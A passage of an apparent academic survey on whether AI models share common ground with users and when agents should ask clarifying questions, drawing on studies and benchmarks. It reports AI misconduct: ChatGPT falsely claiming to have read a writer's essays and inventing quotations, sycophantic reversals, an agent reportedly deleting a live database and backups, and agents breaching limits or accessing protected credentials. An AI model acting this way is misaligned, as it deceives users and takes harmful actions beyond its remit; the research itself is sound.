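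Stalnaker's 2002 definition of common ground requires beliefs about what others accept, even though acceptance itself seems less demanding than belief. His 1973 definition of presupposition may suit a model better. On that definition, a speaker presupposes something if he is disposed to talk as if he takes it for granted and as if he assumes that his audience recognises this. An assistant that asks "Which copy should I keep when the addresses differ?" talks this way. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, count this kind of presupposition among the rich attitudes that philosophers have demanded of speakers, but the definition literally requires only a disposition.

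The disposition would have to be fairly stable, though. Stone and Stojnić cite 2024 research by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, who found that many chatbots frequently abandoned correct answers when users challenged them. If Ana later wrote "There weren't really any duplicates, were there?" and the assistant agreed at once, it would be hard to say the assistant had been taking the duplicates for granted.

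On Lewis's account, the parties need only have reason to believe certain things. The chat window is a good candidate for the kind of situation he describes, because both parties have Ana's sentence in front of them and each reply shows her that the assistant has received it. But it is unclear whether a model can have reasons at all. A thermostat receives evidence that the room is cold, but few people would say it has a reason to believe so. A language model can do much more with Ana's sentence, including drawing conclusions from it and giving it up when she corrects it. It is therefore more natural to say that a model has reasons, though Lewis was writing about people and assumed that the parties were rational.

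Commitments are the hardest to ascribe to a model, because information and skill don't create them. On Geurts's principle, the assistant can be committed to Ana only if she accepts that it is. She might readily accept this and treat "I'll bear that in mind" as a promise. But if the duplicates stay in, the assistant loses nothing by breaking the promise, and she can't sensibly hold it to account the way she could with Ben.

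Perhaps the company that provides the assistant takes on the commitment instead. Stone and Stojnić mention philosophers who defend this idea for older programs, such as those that turn weather data into written forecasts, where designers decided what the output would convey. They point out that nobody at the company makes such decisions about what a chatbot will write. The company may still be responsible, since an employer can have to answer for what a temporary worker tells a customer. But it would then have the commitment while knowing nothing about Ana's mailing. Ana could complain to the company, but it wouldn't share her understanding of the list.

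The second premise therefore covers several quite different demands. The sceptic's case is stronger if common ground requires mutual belief or commitment than if it requires dispositions.

### Do models mean anything by what they write?

Philosophers have argued mostly about whether models have communicative intentions and whether their words mean anything. These questions matter for common ground because, in Grice's tradition, a speaker intends to affect what the hearer thinks and intends the hearer to recognise that intention.

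Stone and Stojnić argue that chatbots seem to lack such intentions because developers train them to produce replies that score highly as the next turn in a dialogue, and nothing guarantees that the score favours replies conveying any particular thing. For example, a flattering chatbot might tend to begin its replies with "Yes", whatever the word conveys. If a user asks whether P or Q is right and adds that he thinks it's P, the chatbot answers "Yes, it's P" if P is right, and "Yes, it's Q" if Q is right.

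They add that the scores reflect the combined preferences of paid raters, not the current user's state of mind. Someone who forms an intention also normally stops considering conflicting options, and it isn't clear that a chatbot's training produces anything similar. Later additions like standing instructions, retrieved documents and step-by-step reasoning may narrow what a system writes, but in their opinion don't make it better at recognising what the user needs to know.

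These are reasonable grounds for doubt, but it is rather hasty to infer what a trained model lacks from how developers trained it. Natural selection didn't favour our ancestors for conveying any particular proposition either, yet people have communicative intentions. To settle the matter, researchers would need evidence about what goes on in the trained model and a clearer idea of what they were looking for.

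Bender and colleagues took a more sceptical view in 2021, arguing that if one side of an exchange doesn't mean anything by its words, the reader's sense of understanding them is an illusion. At the other extreme, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever hold that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent that makes assertions and has beliefs and desires. If they are right, the third premise is false. Stone and Stojnić object that Cappelen and Dever don't explain what a communicative intention would be in such a system, which makes it hard to use their view to test anything about Ana's assistant.

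Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that a model's words may refer to things in the world, but set aside whether the model itself refers to anything. They imagine Luke, who has read a single sentence about the mathematician Peano, which falsely credits him with a proof by Gödel. When Luke repeats the sentence, he still says something false about Peano, because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano himself. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, their marks wouldn't refer to anyone. So reference depends on a word's history and not on how much the speaker knows. A model's words come from text with that kind of history, so they may refer too if the model counts as part of the community. Mandelkern and Linzen find the arguments against this unconvincing, but they don't claim to have proved it.

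Stone and Stojnić make a stronger claim about a chatbot's words while assuming even less about the model. They argue that its sentences have their ordinary meanings whether or not it intends anything, and that the same is true of people's sentences. In one of their examples, a doctor sends a nurse a text about a test at 4pm that was meant for the doctor's child. The nurse tests a patient and can fairly claim to have followed the doctor's instructions, because the words had their usual meaning even though the doctor didn't intend to order a test. Similarly, a chess program makes real moves without intending to follow the rules.

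If they are right, "I've removed 212 duplicates" is true or false regardless of what goes on inside the assistant, and Ana can check it against the file. That is useful to her, but it doesn't make the removal common ground. Stone and Stojnić say that chatbots can produce meaningful sentences without meaning what they say.

Stone and Stojnić's view might weaken the first premise, however, because they think linguistic rules explain much of what is usually credited to intentions and shared context. Their evidence includes the sentence "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." People find it odd because they take "her" to refer to Reagan and think the speaker has made a mistake, even though Thatcher would make sense. Since the speaker's obvious intention doesn't change this reading, a rule seems to determine the referent. Stone and Stojnić believe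 that similar rules help to settle underspecified meanings more generally. But it is hard to see what rule of English could favour D over F in Ana's message, since both fit "clean up" and neither appears in the sentence.

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five things that researchers call grounding, which helps explain why this debate can't settle whether models share common ground with their users. Referential grounding connects words or internal states to things in the world, while communicative grounding is the process that Clark and Brennan described. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some language models can have referential grounding, but they don't claim that those models understand language. Two people can both use "the contact list" to refer to real files and still have different files in mind until they clarify which one they mean. A model whose words refer to real things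 would also have to clarify this with its user.

### What each side has in front of it

In an ordinary session, the user and the model both see some information, but each also has information the other lacks. The table gives examples from Ana's session.

| Who has it | Examples | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and the model | Her messages, the model's replies, a file she attached | Ana may not remember what is in the file, and the model may use only part of it |
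| Only Ana | Monday's discussion with Ben, what the trustees dislike, who "Tom" is | She may forget that the model has no access to it |
| Only the model | Instructions from the operator, search results, descriptions of its tools | Ana may not know that it exists |

The operator is whoever set up the assistant, such as a software company or the charity's IT department. Users often can't see its instructions. Suppose they include "Never delete records without a manager's approval," so the assistant reports eighty duplicates and leaves them in place. Ana may think it misunderstood her and rewrite her message several times, even though it had chosen D from the start. Ben could have the same instruction from a manager, but he would probably tell her, and she would know that managers give such instructions.

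In a study by Poelitz and colleagues, people and a model arranged puzzle pieces together by text message. Only the model received an identifying number for each piece, which it needed to move them. Once it had mentioned numbers like "ID 10" in its messages, people often began using them too. Information that had been private to the model thus became a shared way of naming the pieces.

Even material in the conversation may not be common ground. When Ana attaches the file, she can see that she has sent it but not whether the assistant has opened it. Stone and Stojnić describe a case from 2025 in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It promised to judge them by reading them, then praised a piece it had not retrieved. When she asked whether it was really reading them, it said yes, "every word", and quoted lines she had never written.

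ChatGPT made apparently relevant comments about her essays, which by Clark and Brennan's standards is strong evidence that it had read and understood them. A person would struggle to make such comments without reading the essays, but a language model can produce them from a title and a few hints. Later systems may open links more reliably, but praise for "unflinching emotional clarity" would still be poor evidence that they had done so. Ana would get better evidence from a reply that gave the number of rows in the file and named two people who appear twice.

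*Grounding 'Grounding' in NLP* (Chandu, Bisk and Black, 2021) draws a related distinction between static and dynamic grounding. In static grounding, a system treats its data as common ground from the start, as when someone asks for a weather report and the program looks it up. In dynamic grounding, the user and the system ask, clarify and confirm until they agree on what the user wants, before the system consults its data. Chandu and colleagues wrote that most research at the time assumed static grounding. Static grounding would be enough if Ana asked how many rows the list has, but the assistant can't learn from the file which fault she wants fixed.

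### What memory and general knowledge add

Many assistants can now store notes from one conversation and use them in a later one. The software saves a note such as "Ana's last mailing had duplicates" and adds it to the model's input when it next seems relevant. This can supply much of what Ben had and the temporary worker lacked. Chandu and colleagues want systems to keep a history for a similar reason. Partners develop their own shortcuts, so a term may mean something different to a system that has the history than to one without it.

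A stored note doesn't create common ground by itself. If the software saved the note without telling Ana, she and the assistant are like Fred and Barney after Betty emailed them separately, and she has no reason to rely on the assistant having the information. Ana might also assume that the assistant remembers the duplicates because she mentioned them last month. If the software never saved the note, or didn't retrieve it today, she will then leave out something the assistant needs.

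Notes can also mislead their reader. The note may record the preferences of Tom, who used the same account, or it may be out of date because Ana merged the duplicates herself last week. Ben could forget things too, but Ana has some idea of what he is likely to remember, and he would probably know whether she or Tom had asked.

It would help if the assistant showed the note as it began work, for example by writing "Last month you said people got two letters, so I'll look for duplicates first." Ana and the assistant would then both have the note, and each could see that the other had it. On Lewis's account, this is the sort of situation that produces common knowledge, provided the assistant can have reasons to believe anything. Ana could also correct the note if it was wrong, which would be useful to her on any account.

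General knowledge from training works more like membership of a community. Ana can expect an assistant to know what a postcode is, just as she can expect it of the temporary worker. But she can't use clues such as an accent to work out a model's background, as she could with a stranger. Mandelkern and Linzen agree with a reviewer's suggestion that a model belongs to many speech communities at once because its training text is so varied. In that text, database administrators may use "clean up" for one set of tasks and fundraisers for another. The assistant can have both uses available, while Ana thinks only of the fundraisers' use and doesn't consider that she might need to tell the assistant which one she means.

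So even information that Ana and the assistant both have, such as that charities dislike sending the same letter twice, isn't common ground unless each has reason to expect the other to apply it to this request.

### How often models check their understanding

If common ground takes work, researchers can study whether models do their share. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) examines clarification questions, acknowledgements such as "I see", and follow-up questions, which ask for more about something already understood.

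They sampled 100 conversations from each of three collections, covering emotional support, English lessons and attempts to persuade people to give to charity. At each turn by the supporter, teacher or persuader, they gave GPT-3.5 the conversation so far and had it write the next message. They then compared its message with the one the person had actually written, using GPT-4 to sort both by kind. The table gives the percentage of each kind.

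| | Follow-up: people | GPT-3.5 | Acknowledgement: people | GPT-3.5 | Clarification: people | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 27.9 | 10.8 | 12.9 | 1.1 | 3.1 | 0.0 |
| English lessons | 12.0 | 11.6 | 16.6 | 5.7 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| Persuasion | 8.2 | 1.7 | 6.1 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

On average, GPT-3.5's messages were 77.5% less likely than people's to contain one of these acts, but the gap varied. In the English lessons, the model asked follow-up questions about as often as the teachers did. The model never asked for clarification when playing the persuader, but the human persuaders hardly ever did either, so that difference means little. The gap in acknowledgements is partly due to format, because Shaikh and colleagues counted only messages that did nothing but acknowledge. A person in an online chat may send "I see" on its own, while GPT-3.5 tended to write longer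 replies that might express sympathy and then give advice.

The gap in clarification is more relevant to Ana. In one lesson, a student said that she was the leader of her class, like a president or mayor. The teacher checked what she meant by asking, "Oh, like a head girl?" GPT-3.5 didn't check, but congratulated her and said that leading a class was a big responsibility.

Shaikh and colleagues also measured whether the model chose the same moments as people, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The model scored about 0.11 for follow-ups, 0.11 for acknowledgements and almost exactly 0 for clarification. In a separate comparison on the emotional support conversations, people agreed with each other at only about 0.38. There is evidently no single right moment to ask, but people agreed with each other much more than the model agreed with them.

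To find where the gap came from, they trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, in two stages and tested it repeatedly during training. In the first stage, it learned to imitate sample answers to instructions, which made no measurable difference to its agreement with people. In the second, it learned from pairs of answers in which one was marked as better. The longer this preference training went on, the less the model agreed with people about when to use each of the three acts.

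The preference data probably explain this. Questions appeared in 13.8% of the preferred answers and 18.4% of the rejected ones, so the model learned a slight preference for not asking. However, preference training didn't always make these acts rarer. The trained Mistral model produced more acknowledgements and clarifications than it had after the first stage, but their timing matched people's less closely. In a second set of models, the acts became rarer and their timing also matched people's less closely.

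Telling GPT-3.5 to ask more questions made it ask too many. In the emotional support conversations, follow-up questions rose from 10.8% to 42.3% of its messages, well above the 27.9% for people. It also began to ask for clarification occasionally, but its timing was slightly worse than chance.

These models are now old, and the experiment didn't test how their replies would affect later turns, because each new turn began from the human conversation. The results are best treated as history, but they do point to a cause that may also affect newer models. Raters who compare single answers have little reason to reward a question whose benefit comes later. Poelitz and colleagues cite another 2025 analysis, again with Shaikh as first author, as evidence that models ask for clarification less often than people. They also mention a 2025 study in which people collaborated better with models adapted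 to do more of this work, so the gap isn't a fixed feature of language models.

### Solving a puzzle together

Poelitz and colleagues tested grounding with a joint puzzle task, in which misunderstandings have visible effects. They recruited 40 people in the UK to work with GPT-4.1 by text message. In each pair, the helper saw a pattern of four pieces, and the worker had to reproduce it from the helper's instructions, choosing from 24 pieces, many of them similar. GPT-4.1 was the worker for half the participants and the helper for the other half. In half of the sessions, the helper could see the worker's progress. Each pair did a practice puzzle and then four more that used the same four pieces in new arrangements.

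The design follows earlier experiments with human pairs, so the researchers could predict what should happen if common ground was developing. Some of the predictions held. Pairs produced an exact match to the pattern more often when the helper could see the worker's progress. Human helpers in that condition also used fewer words as they went on, as the directors did in Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's experiment.

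Other predictions failed. Pairs didn't become more accurate over the four puzzles, although the same pieces kept coming back. GPT-4.1 kept writing "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern", where a person would shorten the description to "the checkerboard". Partners shared few expressions for the pieces, and fewer over time.

The clearest difference came when the helper couldn't see the worker's progress. Human pairs in earlier studies made up for this by checking more in words. The pairs in this study asked for clarification and corrected each other less than pairs who had the shared view. In one exchange, a human worker placed a piece and asked "is that right?" GPT-4.1, as helper, replied that it couldn't see her progress and went on to the next piece, when it could have asked her to describe what she had done. A few replies like that might well lead a person to stop asking.

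In another session, a participant told GPT-4.1 to rotate a piece by 90 degrees. In the next puzzle it again placed the piece unrotated, and she had to repeat the instruction. Poelitz and colleagues treat this as forgetting an earlier correction. That may be too harsh, because the pattern was new and a human worker might also have waited to be told. But a partner who remembered the first correction could at least have asked whether to rotate the piece.

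Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, claims that language models in general have no stable representation of common ground, and proposes building one separately, in conventional software that engineers can inspect. The rotated piece fits that claim, but one model's mistake is weak evidence for it. Poelitz and colleagues had only ten people in each combination of role and view, and no human pairs doing the same task for comparison. GPT-4.1 was also well behind the best models by the time their study appeared. They say that newer models, or other prompts and interfaces, might give different results.

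They also doubt that good scores would show whether models share common ground with their users. Other studies from 2026 found that people and models can converge on the same names for objects, but a model could do this merely by repeating words already in the conversation. Poelitz and colleagues therefore chose a task in which the partners also have to place the right piece in the right spot. Correct placement shows that the two coordinated, but it can't show which account of common ground is true of the model, because coordination is expected under all of them.

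### The user's share of the work

People may also put less effort into building common ground with a machine. Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, cites a 2016 study by Kevin Corti and Alex Gillespie, who found that people were less likely to start repairing a misunderstanding when they knew their partner was artificial. The study came long before current assistants, and people's habits may have changed. But if the finding still holds, the user and the model both check their understanding less than two people would.

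Abbaschian is most concerned about misunderstandings that neither party notices. In one of his invented scenarios, a head of state asks an AI assistant to prepare a letter to a defence ministry without saying whether he wants action or only preparation. The assistant writes the letter according to the more serious reading, and nothing in the exchange shows that it made a choice. Ana's assistant could likewise choose X without telling her. She would then read "The list is clean and ready for Friday", and might take it as evidence that they had understood each other.

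This supports the sceptic's worry about common ground more than the sceptic's conclusion. An assistant can still read a particular request as Ben would, because it can reach D from a stored note, a donor's email or a good guess. If "as people do" also refers to how the reader arrives at an interpretation, the conclusion depends on which account of common ground is right and on disputed questions about belief and intention. But human readers don't always draw on much common ground either. On her first morning, the temporary worker shares hardly more of it with Ana than the assistant does.

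The difference grows with later mailings. By her third, the temporary worker will have asked questions, made a mistake or two and heard about the duplicates, and Ana will know that she has. The assistant will have the same information only if its software keeps the right notes, and Ana can write to it the way she writes to Ben only if she can tell which notes it has kept.

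## When to act on a guess and when to ask

An assistant that isn't sure what Ana is taking for granted can ask her. But she has to stop work to answer, and if the assistant would have guessed correctly, the question wastes a couple of minutes of her time. If the assistant acts on a wrong guess, someone has to undo the work. To choose between asking and acting, the assistant needs to know how likely each reading is and how bad a mistake would be.

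### Why the likeliest reading can be the wrong one to act on

Suppose again that the charity drops unresponsive contacts before nearly every mailing. In the probability model described earlier, Ben then gives X a probability of 0.5, and F and D 0.25 each. Suppose also that restoring wrongly deleted supporters takes 60 minutes, while fixing any other mistake takes 5 minutes.

If Ben does X, he has an even chance of causing an hour's work, so the expected extra work is 0.5 × 60 = 30 minutes. If he does D, he will be wrong three times in four, but the expected extra work is only 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 minutes. If he had to act without asking, he should choose D (or F, which has the same expected extra work), even though he thinks Ana probably wants X.

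### A rule for asking

Ben should ask when the expected cost of acting on the best reading exceeds the cost of asking. The best reading is the one with the lowest expected cost. If every mistake costs the same, this is also the likeliest reading. Assuming that Ana's answer settles the matter, Ben should ask if

p × K > c

where p is the chance that the best reading is wrong, K is the cost of undoing a mistake, and c is the cost of asking.

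The table shows this calculation for the contact list. The times are invented for illustration. Asking takes 2 minutes, and undoing a mistake takes either 5 or 60. The chances of error come from the same probability model. Ben, who remembers the double mailing, gives D a probability of 0.757. A reader without that context gives F and D 0.444 each, so either choice is more likely to be wrong than right.

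| | Chance of error | Expected cost if a mistake takes 5 minutes | Expected cost if a mistake takes 60 minutes | Cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With shared context | 0.243 | 1.2 minutes | 15 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Without it | 0.556 | 2.8 minutes | 33 minutes | 2 minutes |

If a mistake takes 5 minutes to undo, Ben should act and the other reader should ask, even though they have the same message. If it takes 60 minutes, both should ask. Ben would have to be about 97% sure of his reading for acting to make sense. He could also act without asking if saving a copy of the list first would cut the time to undo a mistake from 60 minutes to 5.

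The answer may not settle the matter, though. If Ana is only passing on a trustee's complaint, she might reply, "I'm not sure, just fix whatever looks wrong." If this lowers the second reader's chance of error from 0.556 to 0.3, asking takes 2 minutes plus an expected 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 minutes for the remaining mistakes. The total is 3.5 minutes, compared with 2.8 for acting straight away. The decision therefore depends on how much the answer would reduce the chance of error, not on how uncertain the reader was beforehand.

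Asking also has drawbacks beyond the time it takes to type a reply. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists the interruption to the user, the delay until the user answers, and the trust an agent loses by asking too much. (An agent here is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools.) The paper states much the same rule in words but leaves the calculation to future work.

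### How often agents ask

Pu and colleagues took tasks that leading models could usually complete, or at least make substantial progress on, and deleted one or two pieces of information from the instructions. For example, an agent might have to list the "top customers" without knowing whether to rank them by revenue or number of orders. This produced 285 tasks with incomplete instructions: 100 that required an agent to choose among many tools, 85 office tasks in a simulated software company, and 100 repairs to real software.

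Five models attempted these tasks with and without a tool for asking the user questions. Another language model played the user. It had the original instructions and answered only questions about the missing information. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each model asked at least one question.

| | Choosing tools | Office tasks | Software repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 87 | 81 |
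| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73 | 79 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73 | 48 | not reported |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63 | 18 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 32 | 0 |

On the tool tasks, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each completed 32 percentage points more of the tasks when they could ask, counting a task as completed if any of three attempts succeeded. But GPT-5.2 asked in more runs and asked more questions each time, so Sonnet gained more than twice as much per question. In earlier trials, agents reliably worked out the missing information in a fifth of these tasks without asking. GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of runs, so it must have asked in most of those cases too.

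GPT-5.2, which asked more questions than Sonnet, gained 22 points from asking on the software repairs, while Sonnet gained nothing. Without asking, Sonnet had completed 79% of the tasks, compared with 69% for GPT-5.2. Whether GPT-5.2 asks too much therefore depends on the work and on how much a question burdens the user, which the researchers did not measure.

One experiment tested whether Sonnet would ask less if it was told that the user's time was valuable. Across 300 runs on the tool tasks, Sonnet asked 266 questions when its instructions described a user in a live session, waiting to help, and 124 when they described a busy executive. With the executive, it gained less from asking overall but more per question. It also asked least when the missing information didn't matter. But the executive instructions also told it to interrupt only if going ahead would lead to a factual failure, while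 the live-session instructions told it not to guess. Sonnet may have just followed these instructions, without judging for itself whether a question was worth the user's time.

### Do agents respond to the stakes?

The rule also depends on how serious a mistake would be, which Pu and colleagues did not vary. Ji, Zhang and colleagues varied this in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), using DevOps tasks, which involve building, releasing and running software. They cite a 2026 incident at the company PocketOS, where an agent meant to work on a test system reportedly deleted the live database that car-rental businesses relied on, along with its backups.

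Their test set, UnderspecBench, has 69 kinds of task, such as deleting old branches of code or silencing an alert. Each task has 32 versions of the instruction, which vary in how clearly they state the intended action, how precisely they identify the target, and whether they place the work on a contained system or on a shared one where a mistake would spread. The files, tools and correct action are the same in all 32. Agents worked without asking for approval at each step, and a program checked what they had changed.

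The researchers tested three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4, in the OpenCode harness. They also ran the first two in their developers' own harnesses, Claude Code and Codex. The table compares the clearest or safest wording with the vaguest or most dangerous. An action counts as correct only if the agent did what the user intended and nothing more.

| What varied | Agent acted, clearest or safest (%) | Agent acted, vaguest or most dangerous (%) | Correct when it acted, clearest or safest (%) | Correct when it acted, vaguest or most dangerous (%) |
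|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended action | 72.3 | 58.5 | 50.9 | 29.4 |
| Target | 70.9 | 59.5 | 67.9 | 8.6 |
| Potential damage | 65.5 | 64.0 | 42.4 | 43.0 |

When the targets were vaguest, agents still acted in most runs, and they were wrong in more than nine in ten of those runs. At that error rate, guessing makes sense only if a mistake is hardly worse than asking a question, which is rarely true of deletions.

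These agents responded to what a request's wording left open, but the harm it could cause made almost no difference to whether they acted. High stakes alone are no reason to ask about a clear request. That can't explain the result, though, because only 2 of the 32 versions fully stated both the action and the target.

The models may not be completely insensitive to stakes. Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code asked in 42.0% of runs with the safer wording and 47.1% with the more dangerous wording, a difference Ji and colleagues describe as flat. They also note that the study tested only two levels of potential damage. The danger was only in the wording, so an agent that inspected the system would have found the same files either way. Two of the three models were smaller, cheaper ones, so the strongest current models may do better.

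Ji and colleagues think agents ask about targets because a missing target gives them a specific question to ask. An agent that sees three old branches can ask which one to delete. If the instruction is vague about the action itself, the agent may not know what to ask. Haiku in Claude Code asked more often as the action became less clear, in up to 63.1% of runs, but it asked in only 49.6% at the vaguest level.

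The harness also affects how often a model asks. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in the Codex harness but 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after writing a plan or doing a trial run. The researchers suspect that Codex makes asking a more obvious option. DeepSeek-v4 almost never asked and acted in 83.0% of runs. It had the highest share of correct runs, 36.8%, but also the highest share in which an agent changed the wrong thing or did too much, 46.3%.

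### Gaps that agents don't notice

Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern with newer models in *AM-Bench*. They ran each of five models in four harnesses, for 20,160 runs in total. Agents asked a question in 31.8% of runs when the goal was missing, 15.6% when context was missing, and 4.9% when the limits were missing. As in UnderspecBench, the harness had a large effect. Agents in the NullClaw harness asked in 26.6% of incomplete tasks, while the other three averaged between 8.5% and 10.7%.

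Agents asked least about missing limits, although 95.3% of the runs with this kind of gap broke the limits in the full instructions. The cost rule can't help with a gap the agent hasn't noticed. If the agent thinks it has no chance of being wrong, p is 0, so p × K is 0 however large K is.

The instructions were partly to blame. In one task, the agents had to find meeting times, and the full instructions barred them from certain private files. The version without this restriction contained the instruction to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful", and that material included protected credentials. A human assistant given this instruction might well have opened the files too.

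Nobody answered the agents' questions in this study. To estimate how much answers would have helped, the researchers replaced the result of each run in which an agent asked a question with the average for the same model and harness on the fully specified task. On this estimate, the success rate rises from 12.5% to 36.6% when goals are missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when limits are missing. These estimates are probably optimistic, because a user's reply might not restore everything missing from the instructions.

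### Training models to ask better questions

If developers make agents ask more questions, many of the extra ones might be useless. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied which questions help agents repair software. When they removed information from reports of real bugs, an agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. Error messages and similar details of what had gone wrong seemed to matter most, though the sample was too small for a firm ranking.

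They then trained a small model, CLARITI, to write questions for the agent before it started work. CLARITI earned a higher reward for questions that:

- did not ask for information already in the report;
- were specific to that bug and did not repeat one another;
- asked for something the user could supply;
- concerned the kinds of information that had mattered most.

The table shows results on 250 incomplete reports, where GPT-5 played the user and the same agent did all the repairs.

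| Who wrote the questions | Average number of questions | Bugs fixed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 5.2 | 29.6 |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6 |
| CLARITI | 3.0 | 36.8 |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full report | 0 | 41.6 |

CLARITI leads GPT-5 by three bugs, so the two are about equally good. The more important difference is that a user would have about 40% fewer questions to answer with CLARITI.

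Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, rewarded questions for how much the answers revealed about the user's goal. They trained a small model that watches another agent work and can put a question to the user after each use of a tool. In training, they compared how probable the model found a written description of the user's true goal before and after each exchange:

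reward = average log-probability of the goal after the answer − average log-probability before the question

The averages are over the words, or parts of words, in the description. If the model asks nothing, the reward is 0.

They tested the trained model with five agents on customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. The agents' average success rate rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, and the model used an average of 1.2 opportunities per task to ask for clarification. A larger model without this training used 2.6 and lowered success slightly, to 23.0%. The airline results rest on only 50 tasks, so small differences between agents there mean little.

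This reward doesn't depend on how serious a mistake would be. In a simplified version for the contact list, suppose that Ana wants D and says so when asked. The reward is about 0.81 for the reader without shared context, whose probability for D rises from 0.444 to 1, and 0.28 for Ben, whose probability rises from 0.757. Those figures are the same whether a mistake takes 5 minutes to undo or 60. The formula also subtracts nothing for the user's time, so Ben would earn a reward even for a question that wasn't worth Ana's two minutes. In practice, Deng and colleagues found that unnecessary exchanges could distract the model and make the true goal seem less probable, which discouraged some of these exchanges.

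An answer can also tell an agent a lot without changing what it should do. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline. Asking which airline the user prefers would reveal something about her but wouldn't help the agent choose. If it asks when she has to arrive, the answer may rule out one of the flights.

CLEAT therefore values a question by how much better the agent does after asking it than if it had simply carried on:

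value of asking = expected result after asking − expected result of carrying on

During training, the researchers start several runs from the same point in a conversation. In some, the agent asks a particular question first, and in others it carries on as it normally would. They use the difference in results to train a second, smaller model to predict the value of a question. They keep updating these predictions as the agent improves, because a better agent may use the answer more effectively or may no longer need it. After training, the second model has the agent ask a question if its predicted value is above 0. Otherwise, the agent carries on as normal and may still choose to ask a question itself.

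With Qwen3-4B, a small open model, CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten tests. It scored 63.7% on travel planning, against 50.5% for the best alternative, but several other leads were too small to mean much, such as 24.9% against 24.2% on telecoms support. The researchers also tried replacing CLEAT's own measure with information gain when choosing which questions to try in training. This lowered scores in all six settings they compared, and in two of them the scores were worse than with no guidance.

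CLEAT comes closest to the cost rule because it compares asking with acting. But it can be no more sensitive to stakes than the scores it learns from. If a test counts every failed task equally, the agent has no reason to be more careful about deleting supporters than about missing a stray capital letter. The value of asking includes a penalty for interrupting the user only if the test sets one.

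### Why more questions need not help

Deng and colleagues varied how many questions their trained model could ask. Average success rose from about 15% with no questions to over 21% with a moderate limit, then levelled off or fell as the limit increased, most clearly on the airline tasks. They suggest that extra exchanges add distracting material to the conversation.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues also saw success level off, while users could answer a smaller share of the questions as the number of questions rose. This is weaker evidence against asking more, because the researchers didn't set the number of questions and harder bugs may have prompted more of them.

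Users often can't answer a model's questions. By the researchers' measure, users could have supplied new information in reply to only about 37% of the questions from either CLARITI or GPT-5. Someone reporting a bug can usually paste an error message or say which version of Python she has, but she is unlikely to know the order in which the program's components run. Similarly, Ana can tell an assistant whether she wants the duplicates removed, but probably not which matching algorithm it should use.

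When the researchers trained a version of CLARITI without the reward for answerable questions, the agent fixed only 24.4% of bugs, barely more than when it asked no questions. They conclude that unanswerable questions do harm. That may be too strong, because the proportion of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%, which seems too small a change to explain the whole drop in bugs fixed.

A question can also take a lot of work to answer, even if the user knows the answer. The most common fault that Pu and colleagues found was packing several questions into one. For a bug in Sphinx, a program for producing documents, GPT-5 Nano asked in a single question about the user's commands, build files, custom scripts and every stage of making a PDF. CLARITI instead asked for screenshots of the right and wrong output, an example that reproduced the bug, and the software versions. CLARITI sometimes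 asked nothing. It did so for another bug, where GPT-5 asked only questions that the user couldn't answer, and this saved the user some effort without making the repair worse.

### What simulated users leave out

None of these studies put the agents' questions to real users. In *AM-Bench* nobody replied, UnderspecBench recorded the questions but didn't test whether answers would have helped, and in the other four studies a program played the user. These programs usually had the complete instructions or the user's true goal, so they could answer correctly whenever an agent asked the right question. But a user like Ana may not have decided what she wants, or may change her mind when she sees the list.

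How a simulated user replies can affect what a model learns. Deng and colleagues trained a model with a simulated user that revealed information only in response to a specific, relevant question. A more helpful one might have revealed the goal whatever the model asked, which would have rewarded vague questions. But real people sometimes volunteer information. If an assistant asked Ana which file she meant, she might add that Tom was merging the duplicates that night. A simulated user that answers only the question would leave this out, and the study would underestimate what a simple question can achieve.

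Measuring the value of a question is also harder with real people. CLEAT requires many runs from the same point, some with the question and some without. Once Ana has thought about the duplicates, researchers can't return her to the moment before the assistant asked. Huang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this is difficult to do in live conversations and that they don't yet know how well CLEAT works with real users.

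Simulated users also never lose their place in other work or stop reading an assistant's messages because it asks too often. In the experiment with the busy executive, only Sonnet's instructions described the user as busy. So these studies can count questions but can't measure how much attention each one takes. To replace the invented 2 minutes in the cost rule with real figures, researchers would need to interrupt people while they work and time how long they take to answer and return to what they were doing.

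## Whether human conversational norms are the right standard for AI

The cost rule tells an assistant when to ask, but it takes for granted that some readings of Ana's message are right and others wrong. The argument for using the human standard to decide which are right has three steps:

1. Users word their requests expecting a model to read them as a person would.
2. A good reading of a request is the one the speaker could reasonably expect the addressee to reach.
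3. So a model should read a request as a competent human addressee would.

Researchers can test what users expect, but what makes a reading of a request good is a different kind of question, and it applies to Ben as much as to a model. The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that a model's position is similar enough to a person's for the same reading to be right for both.

### Do people write to a model as they would to a person?

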